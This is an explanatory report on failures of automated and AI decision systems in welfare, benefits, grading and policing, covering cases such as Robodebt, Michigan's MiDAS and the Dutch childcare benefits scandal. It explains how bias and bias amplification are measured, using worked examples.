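# AI failures, amplified human bias and public distrust of AI in high-stakes decisions

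## What counts as an AI failure, and how amplified bias is measured

Governments, employers, banks, police forces and hospitals use software to help decide who gets a benefit, a job interview, a loan or a place in a treatment programme, and whom to arrest. A decision system is software that makes such decisions or advises the people who make them. Critics say these systems get individual cases wrong, sometimes by the thousand, and worsen prejudices already present in human decisions.

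Many people distrust AI in high-stakes decisions, and commentators often blame its failures. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) cites a review of government uses of AI in which public resistance was a potential challenge in almost half the cases. It adds that earlier high-profile failures had sometimes helped to shape people's concerns. Testing that explanation requires defining "AI", "failure", "bias" and "trust", because each word has several meanings in the debate.

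### Learned models and fixed rules

Some decision systems follow rules that a person wrote in advance, such as cutting a payment by a certain fraction if income exceeds a certain amount. Others use a model that software derived from past cases. To build one, developers collect examples that each pair a description of a case with an answer, called the label, such as "hired", "repaid the loan" or "committed fraud". A training procedure then adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, without anyone writing down the resulting rule, which people often couldn't write down even if they tried.

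EU law makes a similar distinction. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that only executes human-written rules from the AI Act. The distinction is not identical, because the guidelines count as AI an early medical expert system, which reasons from knowledge that doctors encoded by hand, even though it learned nothing from data.

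Some notorious "AI" scandals involved no machine learning. Robodebt, an Australian government scheme, raised incorrect debts against welfare recipients. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the royal commission that investigated the scheme described "a system of business rules" that could not depart from its defined actions until a person changed them. Anton van den Hengel, an AI researcher at the University of Adelaide, says in LSJ's *AI doesn't make decisions* that the technology "had nothing to do with machine learning". Van den Hengel wants governments to use more AI and so has a reason to distinguish it from Robodebt, but the commission's description supports the claim.

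Public debate understandably groups AI with other automated decision systems. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* observes that automated decisions are older than AI and need not involve it, but that both raise the same worries about error, discrimination, secrecy and accountability. A person who opens a wrongful debt notice cannot see which kind of system produced it. The remedies also overlap. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review and the publication of "business rules and algorithms".

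In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments, with 397 and 622 participants, and found that the term used for a system changed how complex people thought it was and how far they trusted it. A scandal that newspapers file under "AI" might therefore lower trust in systems that share little with it except the name. Psychologists call this spread of distrust algorithmic transference. Grouping different systems under "AI" also makes it harder to find the causes of failures. For example, a fixed rule has no training labels, so it cannot exaggerate a pattern in them.

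### Outright failure

An outright failure is an output that is wrong for the person concerned, whatever their group. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Michigan's MiDAS algorithm, which falsely flagged over 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

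Raji and colleagues started from a database of more than 800 incidents and kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which the technology claimed to be AI or data-driven and a failure of that technology caused the reported harm. They sorted the failures into four families:

- impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face
- engineering failures in design, implementation or safety features
- failures after deployment, when conditions change or someone attacks the system
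- communication failures, when a seller overstates what the product can do

Journalists and other volunteers compiled the database, so it is good evidence of the ways systems fail but poor evidence of how often they fail.

The paper's main argument is that researchers and regulators tend to ask whether a system is fair without first checking that it works. Audits of hiring tools, for instance, focus on whether the tool selects different groups at similar rates and rarely check whether its scores predict anything. A tool that ranked applicants at random would do well in such an audit. A system can also be both faulty and unfair, as when a face recognition system makes most of its mistakes on darker-skinned women.

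### Three senses of bias

In statistics, bias means systematic error, which pushes results in the same direction each time, whereas random errors cancel out on average. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) start from this definition in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards institute NIST, but argue that it misses much of the risk. A model that overstates every borrower's chance of default by five percentage points is statistically biased, but it may treat no group worse than any other.

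A cognitive bias is a systematic error in human judgement. One example is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and trust evidence that supports what one already believes. A recruiter shows this bias when they like a candidate in the first minute and then hear every answer as a good one.

Social bias means systematically treating one group of people worse than another in the same position. It does not require ill will. Schwartz and colleagues note that institutions can disadvantage a group simply because most of their staff follow existing rules. US courts distinguish disparate treatment, a less favourable decision made *because of* a protected trait such as race or sex, from disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral harms one group disproportionately.

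The three senses of bias are connected. If recruiters form worse first impressions of women, confirmation bias turns those impressions into social bias, and a model trained on the recruiters' choices will make systematic errors about women's ability. Much of this happens through a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Hospitals can measure the cost of a patient's care more easily than the patient's illness, but if one group receives less care for the same illness, its lower costs make it look healthier than it is. In recruitment, being chosen by a past recruiter is a proxy for doing the job well.

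### Reproducing a bias and amplifying it

A model that copies a bias from its training data reproduces that bias. Bias amplification is an increase in bias over a stated baseline, and the term is meaningless without one. For example, Bano and Zowghi (2026) describe a simulated recruitment exercise in which two AI models favoured male profiles for software engineering jobs. This is social bias, but to call it amplification, one would also need to know how strongly human recruiters, or the models' training data, favour men.

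An invented case shows the arithmetic. A firm receives 1,000 applications, 500 from men and 500 from equally qualified women, and has 200 places.

| Who chooses | Men | Women | Men's share | Excess over an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past recruiters, unaided | 110 | 90 | 55% | 5 points |
| Model trained on their choices | 130 | 70 | 65% | 15 points |
| Recruiters advised by the model | 120 | 80 | 60% | 10 points |

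The model amplifies the bias in its training labels by 10 points (65 − 55), which triples the excess over 50%. Recruiters who see the model's advice are 5 points more biased than unaided recruiters (60 − 55), which doubles the excess, but they are 5 points less biased than the model. The vendor can therefore truthfully say that human review reduced the system's bias, and a critic can truthfully say that the system doubled the recruiters' bias. If the model had picked 55% men, its amplification would have been zero, but the original 5-point bias would have remained.

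The comparison with past recruiters also assumes that the advised recruiters would have made similar choices without advice. Suppose the advised recruiters are new staff who would have picked 52% men without the model's advice. The advice then moved them by 8 points, and the comparison with past recruiters understates the effect. Comparing the same people before and after advice avoids this problem.

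The unit matters as well. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, use a measure that works with rates inside each group:

Δ = Pr(model assigns the label | group) − Pr(label in the data | group)

In the example, past recruiters chose 22% of the men (110 of 500) and 18% of the women. The model chooses 26% of the men and 14% of the women, so Δ is +4 points for men and −4 for women. The measure counts any movement in the direction of the existing bias as positive and averages the results, giving 4 points. The same model scores 10 on one scale and 4 on the other. On either scale, zero means the model reproduced the bias exactly, and a negative score means it reduced the bias.

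A model trained to imitate people can be more biased than they are. Suppose that each vacancy comes down to one man and one woman with indistinguishable files, and that recruiters chose the man 55% of the time. A model that chose the man at random in 55% of pairs would match the recruiters' choice in 50.5% of cases (0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45), while one that *always* chose the man would match it in 55%. Training rewards matches, so it pushes a slight preference towards an absolute one. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) proves a general version of this result: when the data separate two classes poorly, even the best possible classifier can predict one label nearly every time despite minimal imbalance in the data.

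Models do not always amplify bias. Hall and colleagues created two artificial groups by inverting some images and leaving others alone, then varied how strongly the groups were correlated with the labels. Their models amplified partial biases, mainly when the group was easier to recognise than what they were meant to classify. Models trained on very small or very large datasets amplified less. A poorly matched comparison can also inflate measured amplification. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), researchers gave an image generator prompts identical to the captions in its training data, and average amplification fell to 0.68%. The paper treats this figure as a lower bound because real users do not write prompts that way.

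Studies of people need the same care. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants made parole judgements unassisted, with AI advice, and with advice plus an explanation of the AI's bias, in varying order. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), von Felten, Schöning and colleagues had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients, see a system's advice and then reconsider. They realised that repeated advice could gradually influence even the diagnoses people made before seeing the advice for each patient, so they added the passage of time to their analysis.

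### Comparing two groups

Audits of systems in use rely on a few simple ratios. The invented figures below are for a fraud detection system that checks 1,000 benefit claimants from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants | 900 | 900 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 90 | 180 |
| Fraudulent claimants | 100 | 100 |
| Fraudulent claimants flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Claimants paid without investigation | 830 | 740 |

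The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the system flags as having it. The rate is 90 ÷ 900, or 10%, for group A and 180 ÷ 900, or 20%, for group B. People can easily confuse it with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 53% for A (90 of 170) and 69% for B (180 of 260).

The selection-rate ratio compares how often each group gets the favourable outcome. In the fraud example, 83% of group A and 74% of group B receive payment without investigation, so the ratio is 0.89 (74 ÷ 83). US guidelines on employee selection, which Schwartz and colleagues quote, generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. The fraud system passes this hiring test, although honest people in group B are twice as likely to be falsely accused as honest people in group A. In the recruitment example, the ratio is 0.82 for the unaided recruiters (18 ÷ 22),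 0.67 for the advised recruiters and 0.54 for the model, so the advice takes the firm's ratio from above four-fifths to below it.

An auditor can compute a selection-rate ratio from decisions alone, but computing a false positive rate requires knowing who was actually honest, which agencies often cannot establish. When groups differ in their true rates, an imperfect system generally cannot equalise every measure of fairness at once.

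### Oversight, trust and reliance

Most decision systems in public use have a person somewhere in the process. Human oversight means that a person reviews the system's output and can overrule it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person *in* the loop, who approves each decision, from one *on* the loop, who monitors and steps in for exceptions, and one *over* the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

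Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong, weakens all of these arrangements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a strict way to measure it, which is to count the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer. People with confirmation bias instead accept advice that fits their prior view and reject advice that does not, so the machine gains authority only when it agrees with them.

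How people regard these systems is separate from how they use them. Concern is worry about what a system may do to oneself or to society. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help in an uncertain situation. Reliance is behaviour, the extent to which a person acts on the system's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted AI's competence in mathematics but turned to it at two in the morning because nobody else was available.

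Reliance is also hard to observe. As von Felten and colleagues explain, when a person's first judgement already matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the advice influenced them, so only disagreements are informative. The people who distrust a system are also often not the people who rely on it. For example, a benefit claimant may distrust the software, but the caseworker decides whether to accept its score.

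### What each kind of evidence can answer

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Official inquiry | What went wrong in a particular system, and who knew? |
| Case report | Can this harm happen, and through what steps? |
| Statistical audit | Do outcomes or errors differ between groups in actual use? |
| Test of a model | Does the output change when only the person's group changes? |
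| Experiment on people | Does biased advice cause people to judge differently? |
| Field study of professionals | What do trained staff do with advice in real cases? |
| Opinion survey | How many people say they are concerned or distrustful, and about which uses? |
| Experiment on failure and distrust | Does learning of one failure reduce trust or reliance, and in which other systems? |

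## Official inquiries into government systems that wronged citizens

Official inquiries have powers that outside researchers lack. The royal commission into Robodebt obtained more than 958,000 documents from the Australian government and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Data protection authorities can enter an office and question its staff, and judges can order an agency to explain its methods. Inquiries are therefore the best evidence on what went wrong in a particular system and who was responsible. They cannot establish how often such systems fail, because governments usually appoint them after a scandal rather than to examine systems that work.

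Five cases have left a detailed public record. Only the Dutch software learned from labelled examples.

| System | What it decided | How it produced its output |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–2019 | Whether welfare recipients owed money | Fixed rule |
| MiDAS, Michigan, from 2013 | Whether benefit claimants had committed fraud | Fixed rules |
| ARChoices care tool, Arkansas, from 2016 | Hours of home care for disabled people | Fixed sorting of assessment answers into groups |
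| A-level grading, England, 2020 | Pupils' grades after the government cancelled exams | Formula written by statisticians, using schools' past results |
| Childcare benefit risk model, Netherlands, 2013–2019 | Which applications officials checked by hand | Model trained on past cases |

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services proposed Robodebt in 2015 as a budget measure. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, it was meant to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

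Welfare recipients reported their income every fortnight, and each payment depended on that fortnight's income. The tax office held yearly totals. When the two records did not match and the person did not supply payslips, the software spread the yearly total evenly over the fortnights.

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 (the real rules were more complicated). A hypothetical claimant works for half the year, loses the job, and claims the benefit for the other half, correctly reporting no income.

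| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual wages per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit received per fortnight | None claimed | $500 |
| Wages assumed by averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on the assumed wages | None claimed | $50 |

The tax office's total of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. On that income the claimant would lose $450 of each payment (half of $900). The software therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 in each of 13 fortnights and produces a debt of $5,850, although the claimant owes nothing.

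Averaging can also miss a real debt. Someone who earned $200 every other fortnight and declared none of it would average exactly $100 and appear to owe nothing, although the true overpayment was $650 (13 × $50). The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, pointed out in The Conversation that many benefit recipients have irregular earnings. Students are one example, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

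A person who received a notice had to disprove it, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. Compliance officers had previously done much of this work, such as asking employers for records.

Counts of Robodebt's victims differ because they measure different things. The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Mortgage Business reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, whether or not people paid them. The Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

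Many people could have stopped the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how tribunal members repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging. The department carried on anyway. Witnesses told the commission that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. It ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in 2019.

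The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called averaging "patently unreliable" when used without other evidence, and found that it gave wrong results and broke the law on calculating income. Ministers had defended it as a method the department had long used. Whiteford found it inconsistent with social security policy since the 1980s.

Most of the A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020 was refunds and cancelled debts rather than compensation. Holmes advised against a compensation scheme because it would have been too complex to set up, and recommended higher welfare payments instead, according to SBS. The government nevertheless agreed in September 2025 to pay victims a further A$475 million.

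### Michigan's fraud system

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began handling the state's unemployment claims in 2013. Michigan's unemployment agency was short of money. It had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after the recession raised unemployment and cut state revenue (University of Michigan, 2024).

The software compared claimants' reports with employers' wage records. Like Robodebt, it could spread a longer period's wages evenly over weeks and so create false discrepancies. It then sent an online questionnaire, often to an account the claimant no longer checked, and treated a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. People who had stopped claiming benefits years earlier could therefore be found to have committed fraud without knowing about the questionnaire.

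From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency let MiDAS make these findings without human review, in cases dating as far back as 2007. Government Technology reports that the agency has acknowledged that about 20,000 of the resulting accusations were false.

The two reported error rates for MiDAS are based on different sets of cases. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives a rate of 92%, because only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. This figure could exaggerate the problem, since innocent people have more reason to appeal than guilty ones. A later review concluded that 93% of the computer's fraud findings were wrong, according to the Associated Press (2017). That figure is better evidence because it does not depend on who appealed. Neither is a false positive rate, which would also require the number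 of honest claimants whom the software did not flag.

State officials said the system saved money, streamlined claims and rooted out fraud, Michigan Public (2015) reported. Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a legal aid project for unemployed workers, replied that it had replaced the people who used to judge the cases. In an audit reported by FOX 17 (2016), the state's auditor general said the agency needed to explain better to people why it was accusing them.

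The agency said in the autumn of 2015 that staff would start checking the software's findings. It later refunded money it had wrongly collected. The victims who sued obtained a $20 million settlement in early 2024, after nearly nine years.

### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled and elderly people with tasks such as bathing and dressing. Until 2016, nurses used their own judgement to set each person's hours. The Arkansas Department of Human Services then began using an assessment questionnaire and a method called Resource Utilization Groups. Nurses still carried out the assessments, but software sorted people into groups according to their answers, and the group, rather than the nurse, determined each person's hours.

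In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, severely disabled people alleged that the change had cut their care by 43% on average, according to Justia's summary of the case. That average covers only the people who sued. The programme served about 8,800 people, but neither figure shows how many the tool harmed. The litigation exposed some clear mistakes, including software that failed to account properly for cerebral palsy.

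The judges ruled mainly on procedure. A federal judge found in 2016 that the department had not given people adequate notice of how it now calculated their hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reported that in May 2018 a state judge barred the department from using the algorithm until it properly adopted a rule, and had to repeat the order a week later. The rulings establish that the state introduced the tool unlawfully, but not how many of its allocations were too low.

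The department said in its defence that it had no choice. According to an email filed in court, the federal Medicaid agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The argument has some merit, because two nurses can give the same patient different hours, and a common scale removes that kind of inconsistency. But consistency doesn't help patients whose illnesses the scale leaves out.

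The department used an emergency rule to keep using the algorithm, and the state judge held it in contempt. The Arkansas Supreme Court overturned the contempt order in 2019. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, noting that the department had not shown that it had even asked the federal agency about other methods, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The plaintiffs had won time and a change in procedure, but they could not recover the hours of care they had already missed.

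### England's exam grades

In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams in England because of the pandemic. Teachers predicted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, then used each school's recent results in a subject, adjusted for pupils' earlier attainment, to work out how many of each grade the school should receive. It gave out those grades in the order teachers had ranked the pupils.

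If 10% of a school's past physics pupils had received an A, and a new class of 20 had no better earlier grades, Ofqual's method would give only the top two pupils an A. The third would miss out regardless of ability. For very small classes, Ofqual relied on teachers' predictions because there were too few past results. Private schools teach such classes more often, so their pupils were more likely to keep the generous grades teachers had predicted.

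Almost 40% of A-level grades came out below the teachers' predictions. Nobody can tell how many of those grades were wrong, because teachers had predicted better results than in any previous year and nobody sat the exams that might have shown which grades were right. Ofqual argued that using unadjusted predictions would have been unfair to pupils in other years. That was probably right for the national average, but it did not explain why a particular pupil deserved a C.

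The government gave way four days after publishing the results and let pupils keep the teacher's grade if it was higher, but some pupils had already lost university places. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told a parliamentary committee that the basic mistake had been to believe the public would ever accept the scheme.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros in childcare benefit (DutchNews, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024). Almost half of the applicants the government had recognised as victims by 2022 were born abroad.

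Much of the damage came from the law and how officials and judges applied it. The government paid the benefit in advance and checked it later. If it found an overpayment, the law required officials to recover the full amount, without leniency. Small mistakes could lead to very large debts. The country's highest administrative court accepted this strict approach until October 2019.

Under a separate rule, from at least 2012 to 2019, officials automatically recorded "intent or gross negligence" against parents whose debt exceeded a set amount. This label barred them from a repayment plan they could afford. According to *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022), a study by the Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, a later sample suggested that the label was unjustified in 94% of cases.

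The learned model only selected applications for officials to check by hand before payment. It was not used to decide who was a fraudster or to demand repayment, but it helped determine who came into contact with a very harsh system.

### How suspicion entered the Dutch model

After Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) criticised the model, a member of parliament demanded the model's publication. The Ministerie van Financiën replied with *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), which explains how officials built it.

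They started in 2013 with a list of possible warning signs, called indicators, which included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The letter gives two reasons for including nationality. A criminal gang had recently brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. Staff also said that, in their experience, applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled with the forms and made more mistakes. The model treated organised crime and honest confusion as the same kind of risk.

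Officials then trained the model on applications they had already judged by hand as correct or incorrect. The model kept the indicators that helped predict these judgments and gave each a weight. So the officials' views entered the model twice, through the choice of indicators and through the labels.

Each month the model gave every new or changed application a score between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.05. The applications with the highest scores went to officials, who held back the new payment or increase and often asked the parents for documents. This could take months. If parents did not send the documents, or if the agency failed to record them properly, officials wrongly reduced the benefit. The outcomes of these checks then became new training examples for the model.

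The officials who checked the files saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection. The designers may have withheld this information to keep the officials unprejudiced, but as a result nobody handling a file could notice that it had been selected because of nationality.

Fraud investigators, by contrast, occasionally looked up the scores when they received a tip about a childcare provider, to see whether many of its customers had high ones, according to the 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Investigators could thus mistake a score that already reflected officials' suspicion of foreigners for independent evidence.

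The investigators also searched by nationality themselves. In January 2014, after a tip about false tax deductions by 120 to 150 people, they requested data on every Ghanaian national who had recently applied for benefits and obtained the details of 6,047 childcare applicants. In their own summary, the investigators found no clear link between nationality and abuse. A month after the Ghanaian request, they did the same for 363 Bulgarians because two identity numbers from an earlier fraud case had become active again.

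The model scored Dutch citizens with a second passport exactly like other Dutch citizens, although news reports often say that the agency treated dual nationality as a risk factor. Investigators did look up second nationalities in their manual searches, and the agency unlawfully kept them on file.

### Amplification or reproduction?

The human rights institute compared parents of Dutch and foreign origin among all 527,838 people who received the benefit in 2014, and did the same for 2018. "Foreign origin" covered people with a foreign nationality, a second nationality or a recent date of migration. The odds ratio in the table divides the odds of selection for one group by the odds for the other. When selection is rare, it is close to the ratio of the percentages selected in each group.

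| Method of selection | Dutch origin, selected in 2014 | Foreign origin, selected in 2014 | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned risk model | 0.33% | 2.69% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Fixed rule: high benefit amount | 0.48% | 2.63% | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Fraud investigators | 0.07% | 1.05% | 16.1 | Team abolished |

The model selected parents of foreign origin far more often than other parents. The obvious baseline for judging whether it amplified a human bias is how unevenly officials chose applications for checking before 2013, but nobody has published that. The data protection authority could not check the model's early years either, because the agency had no documentation of the model's training before March 2016.

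The model was less skewed than the fraud investigators, but they were responding to tips about childcare providers rather than screening all applications. The fixed rule is a better comparison in some respects, since it also screened individual applications and did not use nationality. The model's odds ratio was 1.5 times the rule's in 2014 and 1.6 times in 2018. This suggests that the model added to the inequality that already followed from income and benefit amounts, although the two methods were looking for different things.

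The nationality indicator was only part of the problem. In 2014 the model selected 1.43% of Dutch citizens with a second nationality and 0.43% of those without one, even though the indicator treated both groups identically, so other indicators must account for the gap. The model also used income, debts, family situation and the distance between home and childcare, and some of these probably acted as proxies for origin. The agency deleted the nationality indicator in October 2018, but this could not have removed the whole difference.

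The Dutch record does not fit well with a common account of such systems, in which a runaway loop develops as officials check more foreigners, find more errors among them, and so train the model to flag even more foreigners. The Dutch model was trained on correct applications as well as those with errors. Suppose 10% of applications in each group contain errors, and officials check 1,000 from foreign parents and 100 from Dutch parents, finding 100 errors and 10 errors. A model trained only on the errors would rate foreign parents as ten times as risky, whereas one trained on all the checked applications could detect the same 10% error rate in both groups. The ministry says the indicator faded in this way as more correct applications from non-Dutch parents entered the training data. Officials also added some randomly chosen applications, which weakens such a loop further.

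Biased labels are a more serious worry. If officials wrongly marked 5% of the correct foreign applications as incorrect, the apparent error rate among foreign parents would rise from 10% to 14.5%. More checks of the same kind would not correct this, and the model would keep reproducing the officials' mistake. The letter does not say whether cases with missing documents became examples of incorrect applications, but it is plausible that they did.

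Even without a loop, the cut-off could have magnified a modest difference. Officials checked only the applications with the very highest scores, so a slightly higher score due to nationality could get a borderline application checked while changing nothing for most people. Testing this would require comparing the eightfold gap in selection with the gap in actual errors. If foreign parents made only twice as many errors, for example, the model greatly exaggerated the difference. The institute measured who was selected and deliberately left the causes for later. Investigators of welfare-fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam came closer to testing this.

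There is therefore strong evidence that the system reproduced officials' bias. It used their suspicion as an indicator and their judgements as labels, and parents of foreign origin faced more checks. It is plausible that the system also amplified this bias, and the comparison with the fixed rule suggests that it did, but the record does not prove it.

### The Dutch defence and the redress

The agency's director told the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that the model was meant to catch mistakes early and spare parents large repayments later. She added that lacking Dutch nationality could never produce a high score by itself. The authority answered that it still raised the chance of a check. Because eligibility depended on lawful residence, the authority said, the agency could have used a less intrusive indicator that combined nationality with residence status.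 It concluded that the practice was unlawful and discriminatory.

However, it did not find enough evidence of *racial* discrimination. Two years later, the human rights institute interpreted the legal term "race" to include foreign origin and found enough evidence to presume indirect discrimination on that ground. This presumption shifted the burden of proof in individual complaints from the parents to the agency, as the government acknowledged in Officiële Bekendmakingen.

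Several people had raised concerns much earlier. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator in 2013. After hearing the agency's explanation, the deputy ombudsman accepted that the rules were not discriminatory in design but warned that they could be in effect. In 2017 the tax administration told the data protection authority that it did not select parents by nationality. The agency's director admitted in April 2019 that the 2017 statements had been wrong or incomplete.

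DutchNews (2022) reported that the authority fined the tax office €2.75 million over the childcare case and later fined the finance ministry €3.7 million over a wider fraud blacklist. Neither fine went to the parents, but the government offered recognised victims at least €30,000 and set up further compensation routes for people with greater losses. It had nearly finished its full assessments of parents' cases by the start of 2026, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026).

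Payment for the additional losses is much slower. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported in September that the foundation most parents choose for this completes about 300 cases a month, but needs to complete at least 675 for the government to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. The cost may also grow because a new judgment holds the state liable for harm to an affected parent's children. Three members of parliament, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), asked the government about the judgment in December in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag en de uitspraak van de*.

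### Comparing the causes

Robodebt is the clearest case of a bad rule. Working through the cases of a few claimants with irregular earnings would have exposed the problem in an afternoon, but testing the code for bugs would not have helped, because the software did what its designers wanted. England's formula also worked as intended. In Michigan and Arkansas, programming errors added to the harm. In the Netherlands, much of the harm came from a law that required full repayment even after small mistakes.

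Agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands reversed the burden of proof by treating silence or missing paperwork as evidence against the person, which turned errors into debts. This is especially hard on people who have moved house, read the language poorly or thrown away old payslips. It also makes the agency's error rate look lower, because someone who was wrongly charged but gives up and pays looks the same as someone who owed the money.

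Removing staff made matters worse, but putting them back was not enough. Michigan also reviewed about 28,000 fraud findings in which people had played some part, and the error rate was lower than for fully automated findings but still significant. These cases may have been easier, so human review may not explain all of the difference. In the Netherlands, officials opened every file the model selected, but they did not know why they had received it and worked under a law that punished small mistakes. In Arkansas, nurses still met patients and could see when one needed more help, but they had no power to grant it.

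## Case reports from policing, courts and health insurance

Most AI failures never lead to an official inquiry. The public learns about them from lawsuits, court rulings, campaign groups and journalists. These sources can show that a harm happened and how, but they often give only one side's account, and hardly anyone reports the cases in which the same software worked.

### From a security camera to a jail cell

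In June 2021, guards at a military base in Oklahoma checked the identity of Kimberlee Williams, who was accompanying her daughter on a food delivery. They found warrants for her arrest from Maryland, a state she had never visited, and she spent six months in jail. Yu and Wessler describe the case in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group acting on her behalf.

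Security cameras recorded a woman who had impersonated customers at Maryland banks and withdrawn thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent one image of her to Crimedex, a national mailing list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran it through facial recognition software.

Such software turns each face into a list of numbers, compares it with the numbers for every face in a database, and ranks the results by similarity. Suppose it wrongly accepts one in 100,000 pairs of different people as the same person. A search of a million photos would then produce about ten innocent candidates. If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent, and the person at the top is the one who looks most like the culprit.

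Right on Crime's *When technology gets it wrong* reports that software gave a 93% match for Robert Dillon, whom police arrested in 2024 over an attempted child luring hundreds of miles from his home in Florida. Scores of this kind normally measure how similar two images are, so a 93% match does not mean there is a 93% chance that the images show the same person.

Someone then has to choose from the list. In Williams's case, the person on the mailing list sent back her name and photo. The bank investigator told police in one county that facial recognition software had identified her, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that she had been "recognized" as a suspect in the first county's investigation. They could easily have mistaken this for independent police work, much as Dutch fraud investigators could take a risk score for independent evidence.

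The detectives compared the photos themselves and thought Williams looked like the suspect. But the software had selected her for that resemblance, so their comparison added very little evidence against her. They did not check whether she had been in Maryland, although her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma, or follow up a name on a fraudulent cheque.

Confirmation bias would produce this pattern, in which investigators look for similarities and neglect evidence that they have the wrong person. Automation bias may explain why they trusted the name initially. We cannot tell from the record whether either bias, rather than haste or a heavy caseload, was responsible, although laboratory experiments show that people follow wrong advice from software.

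Dillon's case, unlike Williams's, involved a witness line-up. Two witnesses picked Dillon's photo from a group of similar ones, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. Police cited these identifications when they denied that the match was their only reason for arresting him.

A line-up is a fair test of memory only if an innocent suspect does not stand out. When police find a suspect by using facial recognition software to search a large database for the closest lookalike, then fill the other places with people who look less like the culprit, the suspect stands out whether guilty or not. If the witness picks an innocent suspect, they repeat the software's mistake, and a judge may count the identification as a second piece of evidence. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind.

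Police have also made arrests despite plain contradictions. Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025, was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

### A correct match can still identify the wrong person

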